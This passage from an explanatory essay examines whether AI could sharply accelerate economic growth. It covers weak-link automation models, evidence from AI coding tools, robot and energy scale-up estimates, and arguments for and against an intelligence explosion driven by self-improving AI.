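Here a and b are fixed weights, and m is positive when σ is below 1. The gain follows in four steps:

1. In competitive markets, each group's share of income equals its share of the right-hand side. If group A earns a share s, group B's term equals (1 − s)Y^(−m).
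2. As A grows without limit, A^(−m) shrinks to zero and only group B's term remains.
3. The new output, Y′, therefore satisfies Y′^(−m) = (1 − s)Y^(−m).
4. Solving for the ratio gives Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies the formula to three groups of tasks.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Share of income | Gain at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
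| All software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | Output 3.4 times as high |
| 95 percent of all tasks | 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. The figure for cognitive work is based on the assumption that such work earns half of labor income, which is about two-thirds of GDP. For the last row, they assume that 95 percent of tasks account for 95 percent of costs.

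Whether a 19 percent gain is modest depends on how long it takes. Over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, more than the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 did. Over 40 years, it would add less than half a point a year.

The formula also keeps group B's output fixed, which amounts to assuming that the people whose work machines take over produce nothing. Suppose instead that all the cognitive workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there. Labor on those tasks would double, and at σ = 0.3 total output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. This assumption is too optimistic for the short run, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, but many people could retrain over several decades. In the 95 percent case, doubling the output of the remaining tasks would double total output, from 3.6 to 7.2 times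 its original level.

The value of σ is uncertain too. A review of many studies puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at about 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower than these estimates because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are. Computers' falling share of income also suggests that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.6, and those values imply very different gains in output at 95 percent automation.

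### What happened when AI sped up programming

Researchers can test this directly in software, because they can count what programmers produce at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

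The first generation of tools, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. The second consists of agents that edit files while the developer watches. Agents in the third and newest generation work alone and hand over finished changes.

| Stage | Output with autocomplete (without AI = 1) | Output with all three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
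| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready to use) | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. People still had to review the changes, fit them together and decide when a program was ready.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete results. At each stage, developers combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, and the best-fitting σ is about 0.25. In the fitted model, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people's effort at the later stages stayed the same. The newer tools raised releases by more than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The weak link therefore moved from writing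 code toward reviewing and releasing it.

The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so commits may have risen partly because developers adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two programming tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting change after developers adopted one tool and rose 23 percent after they adopted the other, compared with 109 percent for agents that work alongside the developer. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the increase.

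Counting releases may understate the benefit, since a release today could contain more features than one in 2022, but app store data show little sign of a larger benefit. The number of new iPhone apps at least doubled, to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may have no time to try them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be quite different.

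The estimate of 0.25 is close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, but it concerns the stages of making one product. Replacing code review with more code within a firm may be harder than replacing one service with another across an economy.

### How much did past automation contribute?

Jones and Tonetti build on an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who suggest that AI may be the next phase of a process of automation that has been under way for 150 years. If so, past automation is some guide to AI's effects.

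There are no official statistics on which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti estimated this using OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 tasks needed both in 1950 and today, such as attaching tires in a car factory, and estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

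Replacing a worker with a machine brings little gain at first, because a firm makes the switch when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. This estimate assumes that firms usually start by automating the tasks that take the most labor.

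Next, they imagined that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving at the tasks they already did but took over no new ones. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that their share of income fell to almost zero, and making them even cheaper would have added little.

The 87 percent figure depends on σ, but the conclusion holds across a wide range of values. The loss is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen.

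The result is much more sensitive to the AI model's answers. If tasks were automated only half as fast as Deep Research estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't say how much growth would be lost in that case. In the January 2026 version, they called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the old machines at the same rate, although they might have worked on something else. The history is good evidence that growth came largely from giving machines new tasks, but the 87 percent figure is a rough estimate.

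### Two simulations of the future

To project future output, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They simulate the economy from 2020 under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
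| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | About 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2 percent growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that in the first simulation income would take about two centuries to become infinite, even if machines eventually did everything. In the second, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

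A single number, Φ (phi), explains most of the difference. It measures how strongly growth feeds back into more growth:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement at their tasks + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth in total output

If past patterns continue, Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. If all machines improve like computers, the automation rate is 4 percent and Φ ≈ (0.5 + 4/0.7)/3, or about 2. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1 and the share of tasks done by people falls toward zero, but settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. A more exact calculation gives 0.95 for the first simulation, and growth then settles at 19 percent a year, but only in the very distant future. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, small changes in the assumptions determine whether growth ever explodes, though they make little difference to the next few decades.

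The dates in the second simulation are not forecasts. Its growth rate starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the real American rate, so the whole path would start later if machines everywhere began to improve like computers.

Jones and Tonetti have also kept revising their results, mostly those of the faster simulation. In the slower one, income in 2060 was 19 percent above the steady path in the January 2026 version and 13 percent above it in the March version. In May, Jones showed a figure of 15 percent, and growth in the faster simulation reached 13 percent in 2040 instead of 9.6 percent. In July, the blogger Bayesian Investor described the paper as having the same 13 percent growth, with σ lowered to 0.2. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's essay, published in a journal that summer, counts cognitive work as half of all inputs and still finds a gain of 19 percent, which is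 what the formula gives at σ = 0.2.

### Tasks that machines never take over

Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If some such tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

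The slowdown is an example of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen, or musicians would leave. Live music therefore becomes more expensive relative to factory goods.

Suppose an economy produces only factory goods and care, each unit of either takes an hour of work, and people always want equal amounts of the two. If factories become ten times as productive, one unit of each takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, so output rises by 82 percent, and ten out of eleven workers now provide care. Even if factory goods took no work, output would only double from its original level. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as productivity in care.

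The faster automation proceeds, the sooner this limit matters. If past patterns continue, incomes follow almost the same path for 75 years whether people keep a few tasks forever or machines take over all of them. If all machines improve as fast as computers, whether income explodes before 2060 depends on whether machines take over the last few human tasks.

People may keep doing a task because machines can't do it or because customers prefer a person, as with professional sports. Bayesian Investor argues that neither elderly care nor sports would stop an industrial company from expanding. That is probably true of the company, but not of total output. If people want more care as they get richer and can't get it, spending shifts toward care, and extra factory goods add less and less to what people value. But customers' preference for a person can change if machines become good enough or human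 workers expensive enough.

### Are the assumptions too pessimistic?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Weak links would remain, but most would be things like energy rather than human labor. In this view, σ hardly matters once machines can do all the essential human tasks, because human labor then no longer limits output. The model works the same way, so the main disagreement is about when machines will be able to do those tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have much effect on them.

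The objection to the data is fair, but the date is doubtful. Figure's robots still failed at nearly half their household chores in September 2026, and Jones points out that driverless cars have taken more than 20 years since a famous 2005 race.

Coey's broader criticism, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), is that nothing in the model is specific to AI, so it can't capture AI that improves itself. The model also assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have the strongest reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. The software study supports this, since AI tools went from suggesting lines of code to preparing whole pull requests in about three years. But companies also worked on their bottlenecks in the past, so the historical automation rate already reflects some of this effort.

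The formula for Φ shows roughly how much each assumption matters. The last column uses a simple rule from Jones and Tonetti's appendix. It assumes that growth starts at 2 percent a year and that the share of tasks done by humans eventually falls toward zero.

| Assumption | Φ | Rough time until growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue | About 1 | Centuries, if ever |
| σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 1.3 | 170 years |
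| People improve at their tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5% | 1.5 | 105 years |
| Automation is twice as fast | 1.8 | 64 years |
| Automation is five times as fast | 4.2 | 16 years |

These times are probably too short, since the rule gives about 23 years for the simulation in which all machines improve like computers, while the full model gives about 40. Still, the comparison shows that the speed of automation matters more than σ within the range of σ that most studies support. A higher σ makes the most difference when machines take over nearly all tasks at once, as in the 95 percent case.

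The third row tests another of Coey's suggestions, that AI may help people with the tasks they keep. An AI system that writes a nurse's notes, for example, leaves more time for patients. Jones and Tonetti assumed that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose partly by introspection, so it could easily be too low. If people improved by 2 percent a year, an economy with permanent weak links, meaning tasks that always need people, would still grow at its usual pace of 2 percent a year in the long run.

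AI could also make research more productive. In the model, each percentage point of growth in research spending eventually produces a third of a point of growth in ideas. If AI raised that to half a point, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode even if everything else followed past patterns, although probably not in this century.

Removing the list of human-only tasks completely changes the fast simulation but barely affects the slow one, so the critics' case depends mainly on how fast machines take over tasks in practice. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), however, found that forecasts by other economists and AI experts differ mainly because they expect different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better test scores alone are therefore unlikely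 to settle the argument. It would be more informative to see whether software releases start to catch up with commits, and whether the same happens in work that involves patients, buildings or machinery.

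## Could growth accelerate sharply without AI that improves itself?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth stays modest as long as people remain essential to much of the work. If machines could do nearly all of it, an economy could expand its workforce by building more machines. Growth could then accelerate sharply even if those machines never got smarter.

### Labor that factories can make

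Investment alone can't keep today's economies growing, because extra machines need people to run them. A firm with ten trucks and ten drivers gains little from an eleventh truck. If trucks drove themselves, and machines also built and repaired them, the eleventh would be about as useful as the first. Investment could then increase the supply of labor, as it already does with capital.

Trammell and Korinek give the growth rate of the stock of machines in such an economy as:

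growth rate = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $40 of goods a year, and $5 worth of the machines wears out. If people save 20 percent of output, they build $8 of new machines and end the year with $103 worth, so growth is 3 percent. If they save half, they build $20 of new machines, and growth is 15 percent. Output grows at the same rate as the stock of machines, because a lack of workers doesn't make the new machines less productive.

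| Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth if people save 20% | Save 50% | Save 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 15% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 45% | 75% |

Explosive growth, at 30 percent or more, therefore requires very high saving or machines that are cheap for the work they do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI workers could be that cheap. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15 calculations a second, they find that matching hardware cost about $15,000 at the time. At that price, growth in their model exceeds 30 percent without any technological progress if people save at least 20 percent of output, an ordinary rate.

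That result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, an AI worker would cost $1.5 million, and no saving rate would bring growth to 30 percent. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### What would keep growth accelerating

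Moving from 3 percent growth to 15 is an acceleration, but growth then stays at 15 percent unless saving or technology (A) changes. Growth can keep climbing only if A keeps rising, and ordinary research by people would be enough for that. If A rose by 2 percent a year and people saved half of output, growth would go from 15 percent to 35 percent in 35 years. Output would eventually outgrow any exponential, but it would still be finite at every date.

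Output becomes infinite at a finite date only if technology also feeds on output. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, a growing economy pays for more research, and machines do the research as well as the production. The condition is:

r + β > 1

Here r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent, and β is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, including machine workers, grows by 1 percent. The research does not have to be about AI. The best-known estimate of r for the US economy is 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because doubling all the machines would have to raise output by only a little over 60 percent.

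*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another loop, in which production generates data that firms use to automate more of their work. In this loop, data or investment alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite at a finite date. This is a borderline case of growth without self-improving AI, because the machines get better with use although none designs its successor.

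Limited natural resources could break these loops. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy with a fixed supply of land that earns 5 percent of income, roughly the current upper limit for natural resources. If technology improves at a steady rate, growth settles at 20 times that rate instead of accelerating forever. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy that relies on human workers.

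### Does the value lie in research or in ordinary work?

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described faster science as the main way, or one of the main ways, AI will benefit the world. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect most of the gains to come from machines doing ordinary jobs.

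Their first argument is that most US productivity growth has come from sources other than research and development. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development, split evenly between private and public spending. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

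Their second argument is that most of the paid work for a machine that could do any job would be outside research, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

The third concerns researchers' daily work. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of the 14 tasks in an official description of a medical scientist's job required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Among the five most important tasks, only one did. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system able to do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too, so they expect automation to transform ordinary work before it takes over science. They add that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas.

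Critics reply that these figures understate research's contribution. Other firms copy a good invention, so its benefits spread far beyond the company that paid for it. Growth accounting also attributes to capital gains that research made possible, since businesses would have had little reason to keep buying more computers if computers hadn't improved since 1988. Erdil and Barnett answer that research still contributes less than labor even if all growth in total factor productivity is attributed to research. On that assumption, 1 percent more research spending raises output by about 0.3 percent, while 1 percent more labor raises it by about 0.6 percent.

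Others object that curing a disease is worth far more than it adds to GDP. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Barnett replied that he was claiming that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating all other labor, not that technological progress matters less than other benefits. New technology depends on builders, suppliers and technicians as well as researchers.

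### What AI has automated first

Critics also expect AI research to be among the first jobs that machines take over. AI researchers are expensive, few laws restrict their work, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. One excellent research idea can also make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right.

The evidence so far supports the critics on the order of events, since the waves of disruption that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first have not arrived. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. By contrast, American workers as a whole used generative AI for only 6.3 percent of their working hours in spring 2026, and its effects on employment have been fairly small.

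But writing code is only part of AI research. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's longer research assignments, so machines haven't replaced researchers. AI research done at a computer is also easier to automate than medicine or chemistry, where Erdil and Barnett's point about laboratory work still holds.

They have better support for their claim about where the value lies. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Faster research accounts for less than 1 percent of labor productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down. That estimate is probably too low, as the model omits some of the ways research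 and automation reinforce each other, and four years is a short time for new ideas to raise productivity. Still, the scenario shows that growth could reach several times its usual rate with hardly any help from automated research. The paper does not assign the scenario a probability.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, follows the whole loop from investment to output and back:

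1. Investors pay for chips, data centers and better algorithms.
2. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and lets more copies work on each one.
3. These digital workers raise output.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

In GATE, spending on research makes chips and algorithms more efficient, but AI does none of that research and raises productivity only by adding workers. The model is therefore a fairly clean test of growth without an intelligence explosion.

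*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to their model: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't change tasks. With all three, modeled growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive only near full automation.

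The default settings also produced some implausible results. The model projected 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and it put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. One reason is that the model assumes a single planner with perfect foresight makes all the decisions. Another is that it assumes software can replace every worker without a robot body, as Epoch AI acknowledged when it announced the model.

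The results also depend on how easily tasks can replace each other. GATE's default corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, so weak links hold back growth much less in GATE. Potlogea and Ho found that stronger weak links usually delayed explosive growth without preventing it, though this is partly because the model eventually lets AI do every task.

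Some critics call the model too cautious because it leaves out progress in other technologies and AI that improves itself. Epoch AI says the model's output is not its own forecast and recommends using the model to study general patterns. The most useful pattern is that growth rises well before machines can do every task, even if workers can't move to the remaining tasks. But investment in AI is far higher in the model than it is today, even when investors are doubtful.

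### Robots, power stations and factories

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, asked how fast factories could copy themselves if machines did all the work but no other technology improved. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Steel mills, for example, buy ore and electricity, and power stations buy steel. From these figures and data on equipment, one can calculate the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together if the economy reinvested everything it made.

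With robots replacing human labor, physical output would double about once a year. The robots themselves would hardly slow this growth, since a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, which allows for construction delays and poorer ores, estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years with factories running at an emergency pace. This lengthens to about 2.2 years if people consume a plausible share of the output.

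Today's economy could not start at that speed, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Energy would be the slowest essential industry to expand. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that the first doubling of energy production would take four to five years after full automation, or about 15 to 19 percent growth a year. The next would take a little over two years. If people save 30 percent of output, an average delay of one year before new plants start working lengthens the first doubling from 3.8 years to 6.7.

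Robots would also be scarce at first. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers currently make enough of them for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

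Suppose robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière think yearly production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If each robot did the work of four people by working around the clock, 10 million robots would equal 40 million workers, about a quarter of the American labor force. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production later.

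Raw materials seem less of a problem. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much costlier ores would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Computer chips are harder to judge. A reader of Binder's work objected that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could limit growth everywhere else, and Binder had not studied that industry in detail.

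Regulation could slow the process more than any shortage. Binder argues that no ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that stopping automation would probably take lasting worldwide cooperation, but they still count regulation among the strongest reasons to doubt that growth will accelerate sharply. Binder's argument is persuasive about a complete ban but less so about ordinary rules, such as permits for power lines and mines, which could easily add a year to every project.

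Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP, and the two could diverge widely. If people still wanted human nurses and teachers, Baumol's cost disease would shift spending toward them, so an industrial explosion might not bring 30 percent GDP growth. For GDP to grow that fast, machines would also have to provide most services, or people would have to want far more of what factories make.

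### Is this a singularity?

Growth through machine labor is not a singularity in Good's sense, because the machines multiply without getting smarter. They must be capable enough to replace people, but ordinary research could achieve that. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines could do all work at some price, rising human wages would eventually make the machines worth buying, even if they never improved.

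With fixed technology, output grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. If technology improves as output grows, output in the equations can become infinite at a finite date, though a real economy would run into limits on land or energy before then.

Vinge's forecasting horizon is the closest match. Binder can calculate how much steel and electricity the first few doublings would require, so such an economy would be at least partly predictable at first. But Binder also expects AI minds to greatly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to invent technologies that make the calculation obsolete. After that, forecasts based on today's industries would be of little use, even if nobody had ever set an AI system to improve itself.

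## Would AI that improves AI bring a sudden jump?

Machine workers could make an economy grow very fast even if they never got any smarter. Good and Vinge expected that machines would also design better machines, which would soon be far more intelligent than people. Whether this would happen, and how suddenly, depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than any person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

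1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents machines or people from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the conclusion is much less dramatic than most forecasts of a singularity.

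Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce something similar on purpose. The second premise relies on the way programmers keep improving their programs. If machine learning produced a machine as intelligent as a person, better machine learning would probably produce a more intelligent one.

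The third premise is the hardest to defend. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that if one machine is more intelligent than another by some proportion, it is also better at designing intelligent machines by about the same proportion. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is over 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

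Even the first series isn't necessarily sudden, since 49 generations of a year each would take about half a century. For a sudden jump, the generations also have to get shorter. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. That successor designs the next machine in one year, the next machine designs its own successor in six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. But the 49th generation would have to be hundreds of trillions of times as fast as the first, and Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process at some point.

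The argument also works if intelligence isn't a single quantity, as long as one ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and other abilities rise with it. This version fits today's AI systems better, since their abilities are uneven, but it supports a weaker conclusion. An explosion in programming skill might help a great deal with mathematics but very little with physical tasks such as folding laundry.

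### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity.

His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014 only because companies and governments increased research effort about 18-fold. AI researchers might find ideas faster than people do, but they too would have fewer easy ones left to find.

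The chip example is weaker evidence for Thorstad than it looks. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research effort than the last. If programs running on the chips had done the research, each doubling in computing power could have roughly doubled the research effort, far more than the 14 percent needed. Diminishing returns slow a self-improving loop, but they stop it from accelerating only if ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows. Ideas for better AI software may well get harder to find faster than ideas for better chips did.

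Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is local, because it is a single example from a time when the easiest discoveries in computing were still available. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad adds that Turing stood out as a designer, and that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

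A trend can also hold for a long time and then stop. A well-known 1960 model of world population growth projected that the population would become infinite by 2026.

Chalmers had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that the thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations, perhaps 100, if that is enough to reach superintelligence. This claim is more modest, but one example from the early days of computing can't support 100 generations either. However, Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Even a short burst of improvement might let machines transform most jobs, long before they were as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

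### A simple model of self-improvement

A model can show how these opposing effects add up. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Then:

growth rate of S = k × S^λ × S^(−β) = k × S^(λ−β)

- k is a constant that sets the initial speed.
- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.
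- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.4, progress slows by 24 percent each time S doubles, if research effort stays the same.

If λ is greater than β, progress accelerates and S becomes infinite at a finite date. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 0.5 and assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Change in doubling time at each step | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to reach ten doublings | S becomes infinite |
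|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% shorter | 2.5 months | 5.2 years | After about 6 years |
| 0.4 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | After about 15 years |
| 0.5 | None | 12 months | 10 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 7% longer | 22 months | 14 years | Never |

Acceleration need not be sudden. At β = 0.4, a doubling still takes about eight months after five years, and the change would look gradual to anyone living through it. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, and the loop that explodes at β = 0.4 completes them in a little over half the time taken by the loop that slows down at β = 0.6. The two loops diverge enormously in the long run, but the difference could be hard to detect at first.

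Real software can't become infinitely efficient on a fixed number of chips, so the loop must slow down eventually. But the number of chips would probably not stay fixed. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek have studied how feedback loops in software, hardware and the wider economy combine. Loops that are each too weak to cause an explosion alone can cause one together.

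For example, suppose β is 0.6, so that progress from software alone would slow down. If each doubling of S also earned AI companies enough to buy 25 percent more chips, research effort would rise 2.5-fold instead of twofold. Progress would then speed up by about 4 percent with each doubling. This combined loop would take longer to start because it needs new chip factories.

### Experiments need computing power

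The model also leaves out experiments. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

Suppose that thinking and experiments each account for half the cost of research, and that AI makes thinking unlimited while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. In the weak-link formula from Jones and Tonetti, the result depends on σ, which here measures how easily researchers can replace experiments with more thinking.

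| σ | Effective research effort | Speed of progress at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times as high | 1.16 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 23 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so we can't tell from their past progress how well one could have replaced the other. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which should ease the bottleneck. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers still need to test them in large models, and the largest models keep growing.

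Ho and Whitfill, who examined the question for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize. They recommend experiments as the best way to get better evidence. For instance, a company could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover.

Human review, like computing power, can be a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the main constraint at Anthropic as its AI wrote more code. That constraint may disappear if AI becomes good enough to review its own work, but faster code review wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

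### How often technologies jump

Another way to estimate the chance of a sudden jump is to look at how often other technologies have made one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. In 2007, for example, computer chess gained a little over five years' worth of progress at once. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare. When AI Impacts wrote the page, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases.

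AI Impacts then looked for reasons to think AI would be different and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. Developers could make many copies of the first human-level system as soon as they had built it, but the copies would probably replace programs that were only slightly worse. Self-improvement is a positive feedback loop, but such loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. An intelligence explosion could look like a jump from outside, though it wouldn't strictly be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

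Sudden jumps in technology have been rare, which is a good reason to doubt that a single invention will cause one in AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt an accelerating loop in which AI improves AI, since no earlier technology could take over the research that improved it. AI Impacts would find the argument for an intelligence explosion stronger if measurements of this loop suggested very fast growth. Researchers began to publish some relevant measurements in 2026.

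### Can AI do AI research by itself?

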